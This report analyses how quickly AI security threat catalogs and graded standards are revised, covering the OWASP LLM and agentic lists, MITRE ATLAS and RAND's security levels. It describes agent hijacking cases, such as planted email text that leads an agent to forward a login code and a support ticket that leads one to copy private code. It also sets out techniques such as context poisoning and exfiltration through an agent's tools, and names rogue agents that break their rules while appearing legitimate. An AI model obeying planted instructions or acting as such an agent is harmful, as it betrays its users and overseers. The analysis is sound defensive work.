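# How fast AI agent threat catalogs and graded security standards are revised, and whether that justifies separate standards

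## Threat catalogs, graded standards and how to measure revision speed

AI security standards are published requirements for protecting AI systems against theft, sabotage and manipulation. Some are graded, with each level meant to hold off a stronger attacker than the level below. The best-known levels for AI come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research organization. These levels concern the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Attacks on deployed applications and agents, in which an outsider manipulates an AI product already in use, are a different problem.

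One argument for giving applications a separate security standard is speed. Attacks on applications seem to change from month to month, while formal standards can take years to write, so the application half of a joint standard might be out of date before anyone had finished complying with it. Whether this justifies separate standards depends on what "speed" means, because the word covers several quantities that don't necessarily change together.

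Some existing proposals favor separate standards and others favor a single one. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, recommends a single standard with three levels, modeled on RAND's, for both development and deployment. Its deployment part is fairly narrow. It includes proof that a model is running under the approved standing instructions and checks that nobody has altered the weights, but neither would stop a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

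RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It proposes five security levels for them, separate from RAND's levels for model weights. According to the report, insights are hard to protect because they can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas a company can keep weights in one guarded place. This difference is an argument for separate standards, but it is unrelated to how fast the threats change.

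Standards with a wide scope can also coexist with separate graded standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends standards that span the full AI system, including hardware and the supply chain, because attackers can get around a strong defense in one part by going through another. It also recommends detailed requirements for each weight-security level, parallel standards for algorithmic insights, and regular review of all of these. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits and could profit from more standards. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both this paper and RAND's 2024 report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

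### Weights, agents and prompt injection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Weights are worth stealing because they are also a file. An employee who copies a company's weights onto a drive can run the same model on rented computers, without the company's filters or usage logs.

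An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. For example, a chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon writes an answer, while an agent given the same request and a payment card can book a seat.

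Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's or user's intent, often hidden in material the model reads. For example, an agent asked to summarize the day's email might read a message containing an instruction to forward a login code to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the code without breaking into any system. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of prompt injection agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation between them.

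CAISI's January 2025 experiments show why people regard this threat as fast-moving. Its staff tested agents built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated offices, banks and travel services. The strongest previously known attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the staff then wrote new attacks against this model, developing them on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The best succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for.

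The model is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the success rate changed when the attackers changed their wording, even though the type of attack stayed the same. A test built on a fixed set of hijacking messages would have needed replacing, while a threat catalog that already listed agent hijacking would have needed no new entry.

### What a catalog, a standard and a certificate do

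A threat catalog is a published list of attacks or risks that sets no pass mark, so a company can act on only part of it without violating anything. It names and describes each entry, and some catalogs also rank the entries. The "top 10" lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, are a familiar example. Each entry in the list for language-model applications covers the risk, attack scenarios and possible mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The purpose is to help developers and security staff improve their defenses and decide what to work on first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

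A graded security standard defines ascending levels of protection, each with requirements to meet or a class of attacker to withstand, so a builder can pick a level and plan toward it. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes RAND's levels SL1 to SL5 as ranging from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

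Graded levels alone are not enough for an audit. Gekker and colleagues describe technical standards as measurable requirements that organizations can implement and auditors can verify. In their view, a duty to "adequately protect" weights doesn't meet this definition, but named controls such as encryption and network segmentation can if they have measurable properties. They think a monitoring standard should specify how quickly a system must detect an attack and how many false alarms it may raise. Some graded documents are intentionally less specific. RAND calls its framework for algorithmic insights descriptive rather than prescriptive, so someone would have to turn its levels into precise requirements before an auditor could use them.

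Threat catalogs and graded standards overlap more than their definitions suggest, because a graded standard is usually based on a list of attacks. For example, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that the study behind RAND's weight levels identified 38 distinct attack vectors and estimated which attackers could carry out each. If attackers find a new route to the weights, a level can still be defined by the same attacker, but the protections needed to meet it have to change.

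*Conformity assessment*, a page by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so a company that wants a certificate has to go to a separate certification body. That body may be accredited, which ISO describes as formal recognition by another independent body. In some industries, the law or a contract requires certification. Testing is narrower, since it only determines some characteristic of a product. For example, counting how often hijacking messages succeed against an agent is a test, and a certifier could use the result as evidence that the agent meets a requirement.

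A certificate is only as current as the requirements behind it. If a standard had allowed a hijacking rate of up to 15% on the attacks known at the time, the agent in CAISI's experiment would have passed at 11%. Its certificate would still have been accurate when new attacks raised the rate to 81%, because it covered only the earlier attacks.

### Four measures of speed

The revision interval is the time between two successive editions of a document. It is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only publication dates, and standards bodies often set a maximum. IEEE, the engineering association, requires a standard to go through revision at least every ten years to remain active. Intervals partly reflect the subject matter. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, a statistical study of formal standards, found that their survival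 rate depends on how technologies develop and also on the country. Because the country matters too, a long interval does not necessarily mean that the subject is stable.

Development time runs from the start of work on an edition to its publication. It can be much shorter than the interval between editions. According to *What is a standards revision*, a page by the certification company DQS, ISO first reviews a new management-system standard after about five or six years, and a revision then takes another one or two. Development therefore takes up only a small part of the six to eight years between editions. Development time can also exceed the interval if a committee starts the next edition before finishing the current one. For example, a document published every year may take two years to develop.

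Content turnover is the share of entries or requirements that are new, removed or materially changed between editions. Reordering a list or correcting its spelling does not count. Deciding whether a change is material takes judgment, so two careful readers can get different figures for the same pair of editions.

An invented example shows how far turnover and interval can come apart. A catalog of ten attacks appears every month. Over a year its editors fix typing errors, shuffle the order and rewrite one entry, which makes a turnover of 10% for the year. A standard with 100 requirements appears in a new edition after eight years. Its committee has dropped 15 requirements, rewritten 40 and added 25. The two editions together contain 125 distinct requirements, of which 80 are new, removed or rewritten:

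(15 + 40 + 25) / 125 = 64%

That averages 8% a year over eight years, close to the catalog's 10%, although the catalog's editors publish 96 times as often. The average makes the standard look better than it was, because its readers saw no change for eight years and then had to absorb all of it at once. But anyone who compared only publication dates would conclude that the catalog's subject was changing about a hundred times faster than the standard's.

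Lead time is different because it describes a protection rather than a document. It is the time needed to put the protection in place after deciding to have it. A developer might add a rule to an agent's message filter in an afternoon, while a secure building takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) devotes its first draft to requirements with long lead times, such as construction, hardware procurement and building up an organization's capabilities. It aims for AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on the highest level of protection within six months of choosing to, and it argues that this is possible only if the slow work starts now. Security features in AI chips, for example, take years to develop, and customers cannot influence them after the design stage.

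A long lead time can conflict with a short revision interval. If a building takes three years and its rules change every year, the builder may never finish a compliant one. Yearly changes would be no trouble for a filter rule.

### From publication to use

A new edition has no effect on security until organizations apply it. The delay between publication and use is the time an organization takes to notice the edition and decide to follow it, plus the time it needs to implement the requirements. Gekker and colleagues point out that even where fixes exist, problems of distribution, integration, cost and organizational capacity can delay or prevent adoption. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organizations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. More frequent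 revisions would be of little use to organizations without such a process.

Casper and colleagues go further, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They were writing about AI safety in general, so their remark does not establish how often outdated security standards are to blame. It does suggest that faster revision would not fix a good part of the problem.

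A rough formula puts the delays together. Suppose that authors collect their evidence about threats when they start work on an edition, and that users keep to the old edition until they have adopted the new one. Just before the switch, the evidence behind the users' defenses has reached its greatest age:

greatest age = development time + revision interval + adoption delay

The figures below are invented, like those above.

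| Document | Development time | Revision interval | Adoption delay | Greatest age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog, reissued yearly | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Same catalog, reissued monthly | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | 10 months |
| Standard, reissued every eight years | 2 years | 8 years | 2 years | 12 years |
| Same standard, reissued every two years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |

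Moving the catalog from yearly to monthly editions cuts the greatest age of its evidence by about half. Publishing even more often could save at most one more month, because writing and adoption take up nine of the remaining ten. A shorter interval cuts the standard's greatest age by six years, provided its users can still adopt each edition within two years, which they probably cannot do if it requires a new building. The formula gives a worst case, since a committee that accepts late additions will publish newer evidence than the table indicates.

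Old evidence does not always mean weak protection, so content turnover matters here too. A requirement to give an agent access only to the files it needs for its task limits the damage from a hijacking, whatever words the attacker uses. That requirement may be just as sound twelve years after publication, while a list of forbidden phrases could be useless within a week.

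## The OWASP lists for language-model applications and agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications ranks the security risks of products built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots and most agents. In December 2025 OWASP added a second list, for agents. Both lists come from its GenAI Security Project, an open community of security practitioners.

### Three main editions in three years

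OWASP released the first edition in August 2023 and version 1.1 that October. Version 1.1 kept the same ten risks, so it was closer to a correction than a new edition. The 2025 edition came out on November 18, 2024, about 15 months after the first, and the 2026 edition came out in the first days of August 2026, about 21 months later. The second gap was longer even though companies were putting agents into ordinary use during it.

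The exact date of the latest edition is unclear. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese IT site, reports that the download page gave August 3, the cover gave August 4, and a later copy listed the publication date as pending. The bigger problem for users was that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest on August 12. The web page for OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) shows that in November, three months after the new edition came out, the site's menu still offered only the 2025 and 2023 lists. Anyone who relied on that menu got a list that was almost two years old.

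### Turnover from 2025 to 2026

The Excessive Agency category means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Improper Output Handling means passing a model's output to another program without checking it, so that a web page might run harmful code the model has written. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concern the search systems that turn documents into numbers and fetch relevant documents for the model. SC Media explains that such a weakness might let one customer of a shared service infer what is in another customer's documents. Unbounded Consumption covers requests that use up computing power or money without limit.

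The table shows what happened to each 2025 category in the 2026 edition. The descriptions of changes in scope come mainly from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by the web-security company Invicti.

| 2025 category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Places moved | Change of scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | More on instructions hidden in images and audio, or stored in an agent's memory |
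| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | None noted |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | 1 | Includes misplaced trust in model files and similar components |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | 1 | Takes in sabotage through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | 5 | Adds command-line terminals and programs that fetch links automatically |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | 3 | Adds references to the agentic list |
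| System Prompt Leakage | 7 | 8 | 1 | Becomes Hidden Context Exposure |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 | None |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 2 | Adds wrong outputs that trigger actions |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | Shifts from disrupted service to attacks that are cheap to launch and expensive to serve |
| Total | | | 18 | |

Every 2025 category has a successor, and OWASP renamed only one, System Prompt Leakage. The new name, Hidden Context Exposure, covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and other material that the model reads but the user doesn't see, such as descriptions of its tools. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover all of it.

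The ten entries moved by 18 places in total. A complete reversal would move them by 50, the maximum, and a random shuffle by 33 on average, so the new order is still clearly related to the old one. Improper Output Handling moved furthest, falling from fifth to tenth. Unbounded Consumption climbed the most, by four places, although Invicti names Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third, as the biggest climber.

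An entry's rank is a poor guide to how much OWASP rewrote it. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, finds little new text in the Excessive Agency entry. The column explains that a risk OWASP had already described began to show up in practice. Prompt Injection stayed in first place but gained a good deal of text about agents. In one of the entry's examples, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or bug report. An employee's AI assistant reads it and copies private code or dumps a database, using access rights the attacker lacks.

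### The earlier revision and the disappearance of Model Theft

The revision from 2023 to 2025 changed more of the categories. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft as separate entries and added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. It also broadened Training Data Poisoning into Data and Model Poisoning, turned Model Denial of Service into Unbounded Consumption, and recast Overreliance, which was about users trusting a model too much, as Misinformation.

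The Cyber Panel (2025), a security blog, counts five new entries in that edition, compared with two in the count above. The three additional entries are Excessive Agency, Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption. Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption can be counted as new if one ignores their predecessors, but Excessive Agency was already eighth on the 2023 list.

The next table shows the turnover under three definitions of a material change. The editions before and after the earlier revision contain 12 distinct categories between them, and those before and after the later revision contain 10.

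| Changes counted | 2023 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories added or dropped | 4 of 12 (33%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Also categories renamed with a new scope | 7 of 12 (58%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Also categories that kept their name but grew | at least 9 of 12 (75%) | about 7 of 10 (70%) |

Turnover fell from about 45% a year to about 6% on the middle count, but only from about 60% to about 40% on the widest. Two revisions are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that OWASP has settled on its categories and is still adding to what they contain.

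How much the 2026 changes matter to a company depends on how it uses the list. A company that organizes its risk register by OWASP's ten headings would have had to change one label, but one with a set of tests for each heading had much more to do. For example, tests for Improper Output Handling written from the 2025 edition could easily have missed malicious control characters sent to a programmer's terminal.

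The 2023 list of application risks also covered weight security. Its tenth entry, Model Theft, included anyone who gained access to a proprietary model and copied it, for example by breaking into a server and taking the weights, which is the threat RAND's levels address. The 2025 edition moved part of this risk into Unbounded Consumption, where it remains. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 version of that entry includes attackers who steal intellectual property through model cloning. They send a model a very large number of questions and train an imitation on the answers, without accessing the original file.

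Since November 2024, OWASP's best-known AI list has had no separate heading for the theft of a weights file, so the list overlaps less with RAND's levels than it would have in 2023. This separation came from a decision about which risks belong together, and it would make sense even if both kinds of attack changed at the same speed.

### Votes and incidents

OWASP based the earlier editions on the judgment of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company that interviewed the project's co-founder Steve Wilson. The classifiers identified 6,639 incidents (86%) with enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave 75% of the weight to the practitioners' vote and 25%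 to the incidents.

OWASP gave the vote more weight than the incident data because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one unrepresentative year of data could otherwise overturn. The project leaders considered a one-quarter weight for the incident data enough to move an entry when the vote and the incidents were far apart. Wilson told ReversingLabs this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use.

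Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap of any entry, and it finished two places higher than in 2025. Excessive Agency rose with support from both sources. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by another security vendor, attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to the practitioners, who had begun to notice its cost on their invoices. Some of the 18 places of movement therefore reflect the new ranking method. If OWASP had used incident data in 2024, Misinformation might already have ranked higher and moved less in 2026.

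Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects companies' efforts to defend against it, and the danger would return if those efforts stopped.

The explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a harmless threat would also produce few records. The count could also be low because vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular software products, so a company whose agent obeys a malicious email may have nothing to report to them. A classifier might also file an attack under its result. If an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal customer records, the incident could reasonably count as either prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure.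 A better test would be whether companies with weak defenses suffer more injections than companies with strong ones.

The published weights don't fully explain how prompt injection kept first place either. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the places. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident record, so its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure is the one category on which Invicti reports full agreement between the two sources, and it would beat that if both had ranked it second or third. OWASP probably combined something more detailed than ranks, such as scores that reflected a large lead in the vote, or made an allowance for the defense effect.

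### Why prompt injection stays in first place

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. Wilson recalls that it first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent of this separation, so each defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

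Wilson also believes that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to recognize them. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, which sells security products, and *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) recommends keeping both roles in mind when reading Wilson's arguments. But CAISI's hijacking experiment is independent evidence that attackers can improve quickly.

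OWASP's main recommendation in 2026 is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to design the surrounding system to prevent serious harm when that happens. For example, an email assistant that can read messages but not send them can't forward a login code, however persuasive a malicious message is. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, sees this as a change from the 2025 edition, which Hayes reads as leaving some hope that a model could resist being fooled. The change is mostly in emphasis, since OWASP already warned in its 2023 entry on prompt injection that there was no complete way to prevent it within the model, and advised developers to limit the model's privileges and require human approval for sensitive operations.

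A requirement based on that 2023 advice would still be sound. Hayes argues that permissions can be strict and predictable even when the model isn't, so an auditor could check them.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, is less convinced. Reviewers can inspect and approve a finished piece of traditional software, but an agent produces its behavior anew each time it runs. Maccherone expects companies to respond to OWASP's advice by adding approval steps, and would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. Maccherone also thinks restricting agents too tightly will stop them from finding and fixing their own security flaws.

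The objection partly holds against a standard that relies on approving an agent's behavior in advance. It is much weaker against a limit on access, because nobody needs to predict what an agent will do with a customer database if the agent has no credentials for it. Some agents need broad access to be useful, though, and for them Maccherone's fast detection of failures would be a sensible addition.

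### Six agentic publications, one of them a second edition

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the part of the GenAI project that deals with agents, has published more often than the LLM list is scheduled to be revised. Its first publication, in February 2025, was *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, a catalog of 15 threats. It issued guides on securing and governing agentic applications in July 2025 and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

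In June 2026 OWASP released a maturity framework, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a way to match an organization's governance to the agents it deploys. That month Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported the creation of an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with everyday security operations. In September OWASP (2026) announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they are running. *Securing Agentic Applications V2* came out on November 10, 2026, with advice on architecture, access controls and testing for single agents and groups of agents.

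Counting the July guides as one, these make six releases in 21 months, roughly two to six months apart. Five of the six were new publications, so those gaps are not revision intervals. The only second edition among them, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, appeared a little over 15 months after the first, about the same as the shorter gap between editions of the LLM list. OWASP does update one agentic document every quarter, but it is a map of the security tools on the market, so its schedule is weak evidence of how fast attacks change.

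The agentic Top 10 also took a long time to write. OWASP (2025) reported more than a year of research, review and refinement, with contributions from over 100 people and organizations. The review board included representatives of the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security nevertheless praised the list's "remarkably quick turnaround". ISO needs a comparable one or two years to revise a management-system standard, so even a catalog, which has no requirements to negotiate, can take about as long to develop as a formal standard. OWASP also writes graded standards for application security, the ASVS and its AI counterpart AISVS, which have their own schedules.

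OWASP published its agentic Top 10, which has "2026" in its title, on December 9, 2025. On December 2, 2026, OWASP's page for the list still carried that edition, and no newer one had appeared. With only one edition, the list has no revision interval or turnover to measure.

### The ten agentic risks

The table matches each agentic risk to the nearest category on the 2025 LLM list, which was current when the agentic list came out. The matches are judgment calls. The descriptions of the last three follow CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary page from a company that sells risk-management software.

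| Agentic risk | What happens | Nearest 2025 LLM category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Text from outside redirects the agent's objective | Prompt Injection |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Excessive Agency |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits the access rights the agent holds | Excessive Agency |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a malicious or compromised component | Supply Chain |
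| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that an attacker has influenced | Improper Output Handling |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false material in what the agent remembers or retrieves | Data and Model Poisoning |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether anyone altered them | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One bad decision spreads through connected agents | None |
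| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The agent's account of an action misleads the person who has to approve it | Misinformation |
| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent breaks its rules while appearing legitimate | None |

Seven of the ten risks on the agent list restate risks from the LLM list for systems that can act. For example, prompt injection becomes goal hijacking when the model has tools. The other three had no heading on the LLM list, but two are familiar from other fields. Network engineers have long checked the origin of messages, and cascading failures are a standard problem in power grids. The third, Rogue Agents, is the most distinctive, although it resembles the old problem of an employee who abuses legitimate access. All three had forerunners in OWASP's February 2025 catalog, which included poisoned communication between agents, cascading hallucinations and rogue agents.

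The second list helps to explain the low turnover of the first. OWASP distinguishes between a model that works as a component inside an application, which the LLM list covers, and a model that acts, with tools, a memory and effects on other systems. Risks that arise only for the second kind went into the new document, so the LLM list didn't have to make room for them. Treating the two lists as a single catalog gives a fairer figure. Between November 2024 and August 2026 this combined catalog gained three categories and renamed one:

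(3 + 1) / 13 = 31%

That is about 18% a year, three times the rate for the LLM list alone when counted the same way, but still modest for a period in which agents became common. The lists also overlap somewhat in subject, because Excessive Agency, which is largely about agents, stayed on the LLM list and rose to third place.

Users of either list have to turn its entries into specific protections themselves. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) translates each agentic risk into controls, warning signs to monitor and points at which managers should review the system. For goal hijacking, the first control is to keep the developer's instructions separate from outside data and treat all retrieved text as untrusted until it is validated. Trent finds the same themes in May 2026 guidance from cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States,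 the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The agencies recommend giving agents low-risk tasks first, with as few access rights as possible and human oversight.

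## MITRE ATLAS and its move to monthly releases

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalog of the methods attackers use against AI. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 and modeled the catalog on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has well over a hundred specific methods, compared with ten broad risks in each OWASP list, so MITRE can record small changes that would fall under an existing heading in an OWASP list.

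### How ATLAS is built

*MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, describes the five kinds of entry in ATLAS. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting data out of a system. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the method. A mitigation is a defense against particular techniques. A case study describes one attack step by step and matches the steps to techniques.

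Suppose an attacker wants an agent to hand over customer records. ATLAS classes this goal under the tactic Exfiltration. One technique for it is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker makes the agent send the data out with one of its tools, such as email.

EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from a training company, describes another technique under the same tactic, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, which covers extracting data from an AI system by conventional hacking. Copying a file of model weights over a network would fit there. ATLAS therefore covers both weight theft and the manipulation of agents in one document with one release schedule. Combining them is easier in a catalog than in a standard because nobody has to comply with a catalog, but MITRE has been able to keep updating the faster-changing material on agents while also covering weight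 theft.

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The website checks that uploaded case studies follow a fixed format, according to MITRE's technical notes as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. This check can't establish that the attack happened. MITRE's scripts combine the published entries into a single data file, which the website displays.

The case studies in the 2024 release came from real attacks or from realistic exercises by red teams, testers who play the attacker, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). The Center, which is part of MITRE, launched a website in September 2024 where organizations can report AI incidents.

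Outside research can take a few months to become a published entry. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, launched its own list of attack techniques in October 2024. In March 2025, ATLAS added eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study from that list (Zenity Labs, *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*). A single incident can also lead to a new entry. In the SesameOp case, attackers sent commands to a backdoor through OpenAI's Assistants service, so their traffic resembled ordinary use of AI. Zenity contributed the case study and reports that it inspired one of the new techniques in the first ATLAS update of 2026.

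### From quarterly to monthly

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 18 dated updates from June 2021 to October 2025. That is 17 intervals in 52 months:

52 / 17 ≈ 3.1 months

The longest gap between releases was seven months, from March to October 2024, and several gaps lasted only one month. Some updates added little. The June and October 2021 editions both had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, and the only growth was two case studies.

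On May 6, 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. It was already close to that pace. Vectra AI dates version 5.1.0 to November 2025 and version 5.4.0 to February 2026, or four numbered versions in about four months. More updates followed in April. MITRE (2026) dated the next release May 27 and numbered it 2026.05, a format that suits a monthly schedule.

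It is unclear whether the monthly pace held after that. A copy of the data file made on June 23 still contained the May release. EC-Council published higher counts on August 19 but gave no version number, so the counts don't show how many releases came in between.

The table shows how ATLAS has grown. The November figures are Vectra AI's, the August figures are EC-Council's, and the others come from MITRE's own data. EC-Council's count of 170 techniques almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since MITRE's file had only 101 techniques in May.

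| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 with sub-techniques | – | 35 | 57 |

ATLAS gained about 9 techniques a year between October 2021 and September 2025. Over the next eight months it gained 35, a rate of about 52 a year. The rate of new case studies also rose, from about 5 a year to about 26.

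Attackers may well have become more inventive as agents spread, but MITRE also had more help. Its Secure AI project, which began in 2024, brought in 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A catalog with more contributors will grow faster even if attacks don't, so it's impossible to tell from the counts alone how much of the growth came from each cause.

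ATLAS had 16 tactics in both 2021 and 2026, while the number of techniques more than tripled. MITRE did change the set of tactics somewhat, for example by adding Command and Control in November 2025. Still, a requirement based on an attacker's goal, such as limiting what data can leave a system, would probably have needed less rewriting than one based on particular methods.

### New methods and new names

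The September 2025 update is a good test of how much of the growth consists of new attacks. MITRE developed its agent entries with Zenity, which counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques for agents. MITRE's notes list 15 new entries in all, made up of seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

The next table compares the seven techniques with older methods. These comparisons are judgment calls. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a model to use in its answer.

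| New technique | What the attacker does | Closest older method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants material in an agent's memory or conversation | Prompt injection, with a longer-lasting effect |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes an agent's settings to keep control of it | Tampering with a program's settings |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Takes passwords or keys from an agent's settings | Reading passwords from settings files |
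| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out what an agent knows, which tools it has and what activates it | Scouting a network before an attack |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses a model's document search to find passwords | Searching shared folders for passwords |
| Data from AI Services | Collects data through the databases and tools behind an AI service | Copying data from a company database |
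| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes an agent send data out with its own tools | Sending stolen data through a legitimate service |

Seven of the eight sub-techniques belong to techniques in this table. For example, context poisoning has one sub-technique for memory and one for conversation threads. The eighth is a type of prompt injection triggered by an action or event in the victim's systems.

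Five of the seven techniques apply familiar methods to a new target. An administrator who already keeps passwords out of settings files would need to extend that rule to agents, not adopt a new kind of defense. The other two, context poisoning and exfiltration through tools, are more distinctive because they depend on the agent's own behavior. In context poisoning, the agent has to treat planted text as guidance, and in exfiltration through tools, it has to carry out the theft itself.

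The turnover of this edition depends heavily on which changes count:

- All 15 new entries and the renamed one make up 16 of 112 techniques and sub-techniques, or 14%.
- The seven new techniques make up 11% of the 66 techniques.
- The two most distinctive ones make up 3%.

Even 3% is a lot for an update that came a month after the previous one. But the number of new defenses needed is smaller than the number of new entries.

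### What the maturity labels make possible

The same update introduced a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. MITRE defines three:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has used it effectively on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

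Users can now filter the ATLAS website by these labels. A standard that changes slowly could use them too, by requiring protection only against Realized techniques. It would then not need revising for many of the monthly additions until there was evidence of real use, and companies would not have to spend money defending against attacks that may never occur outside the laboratory.

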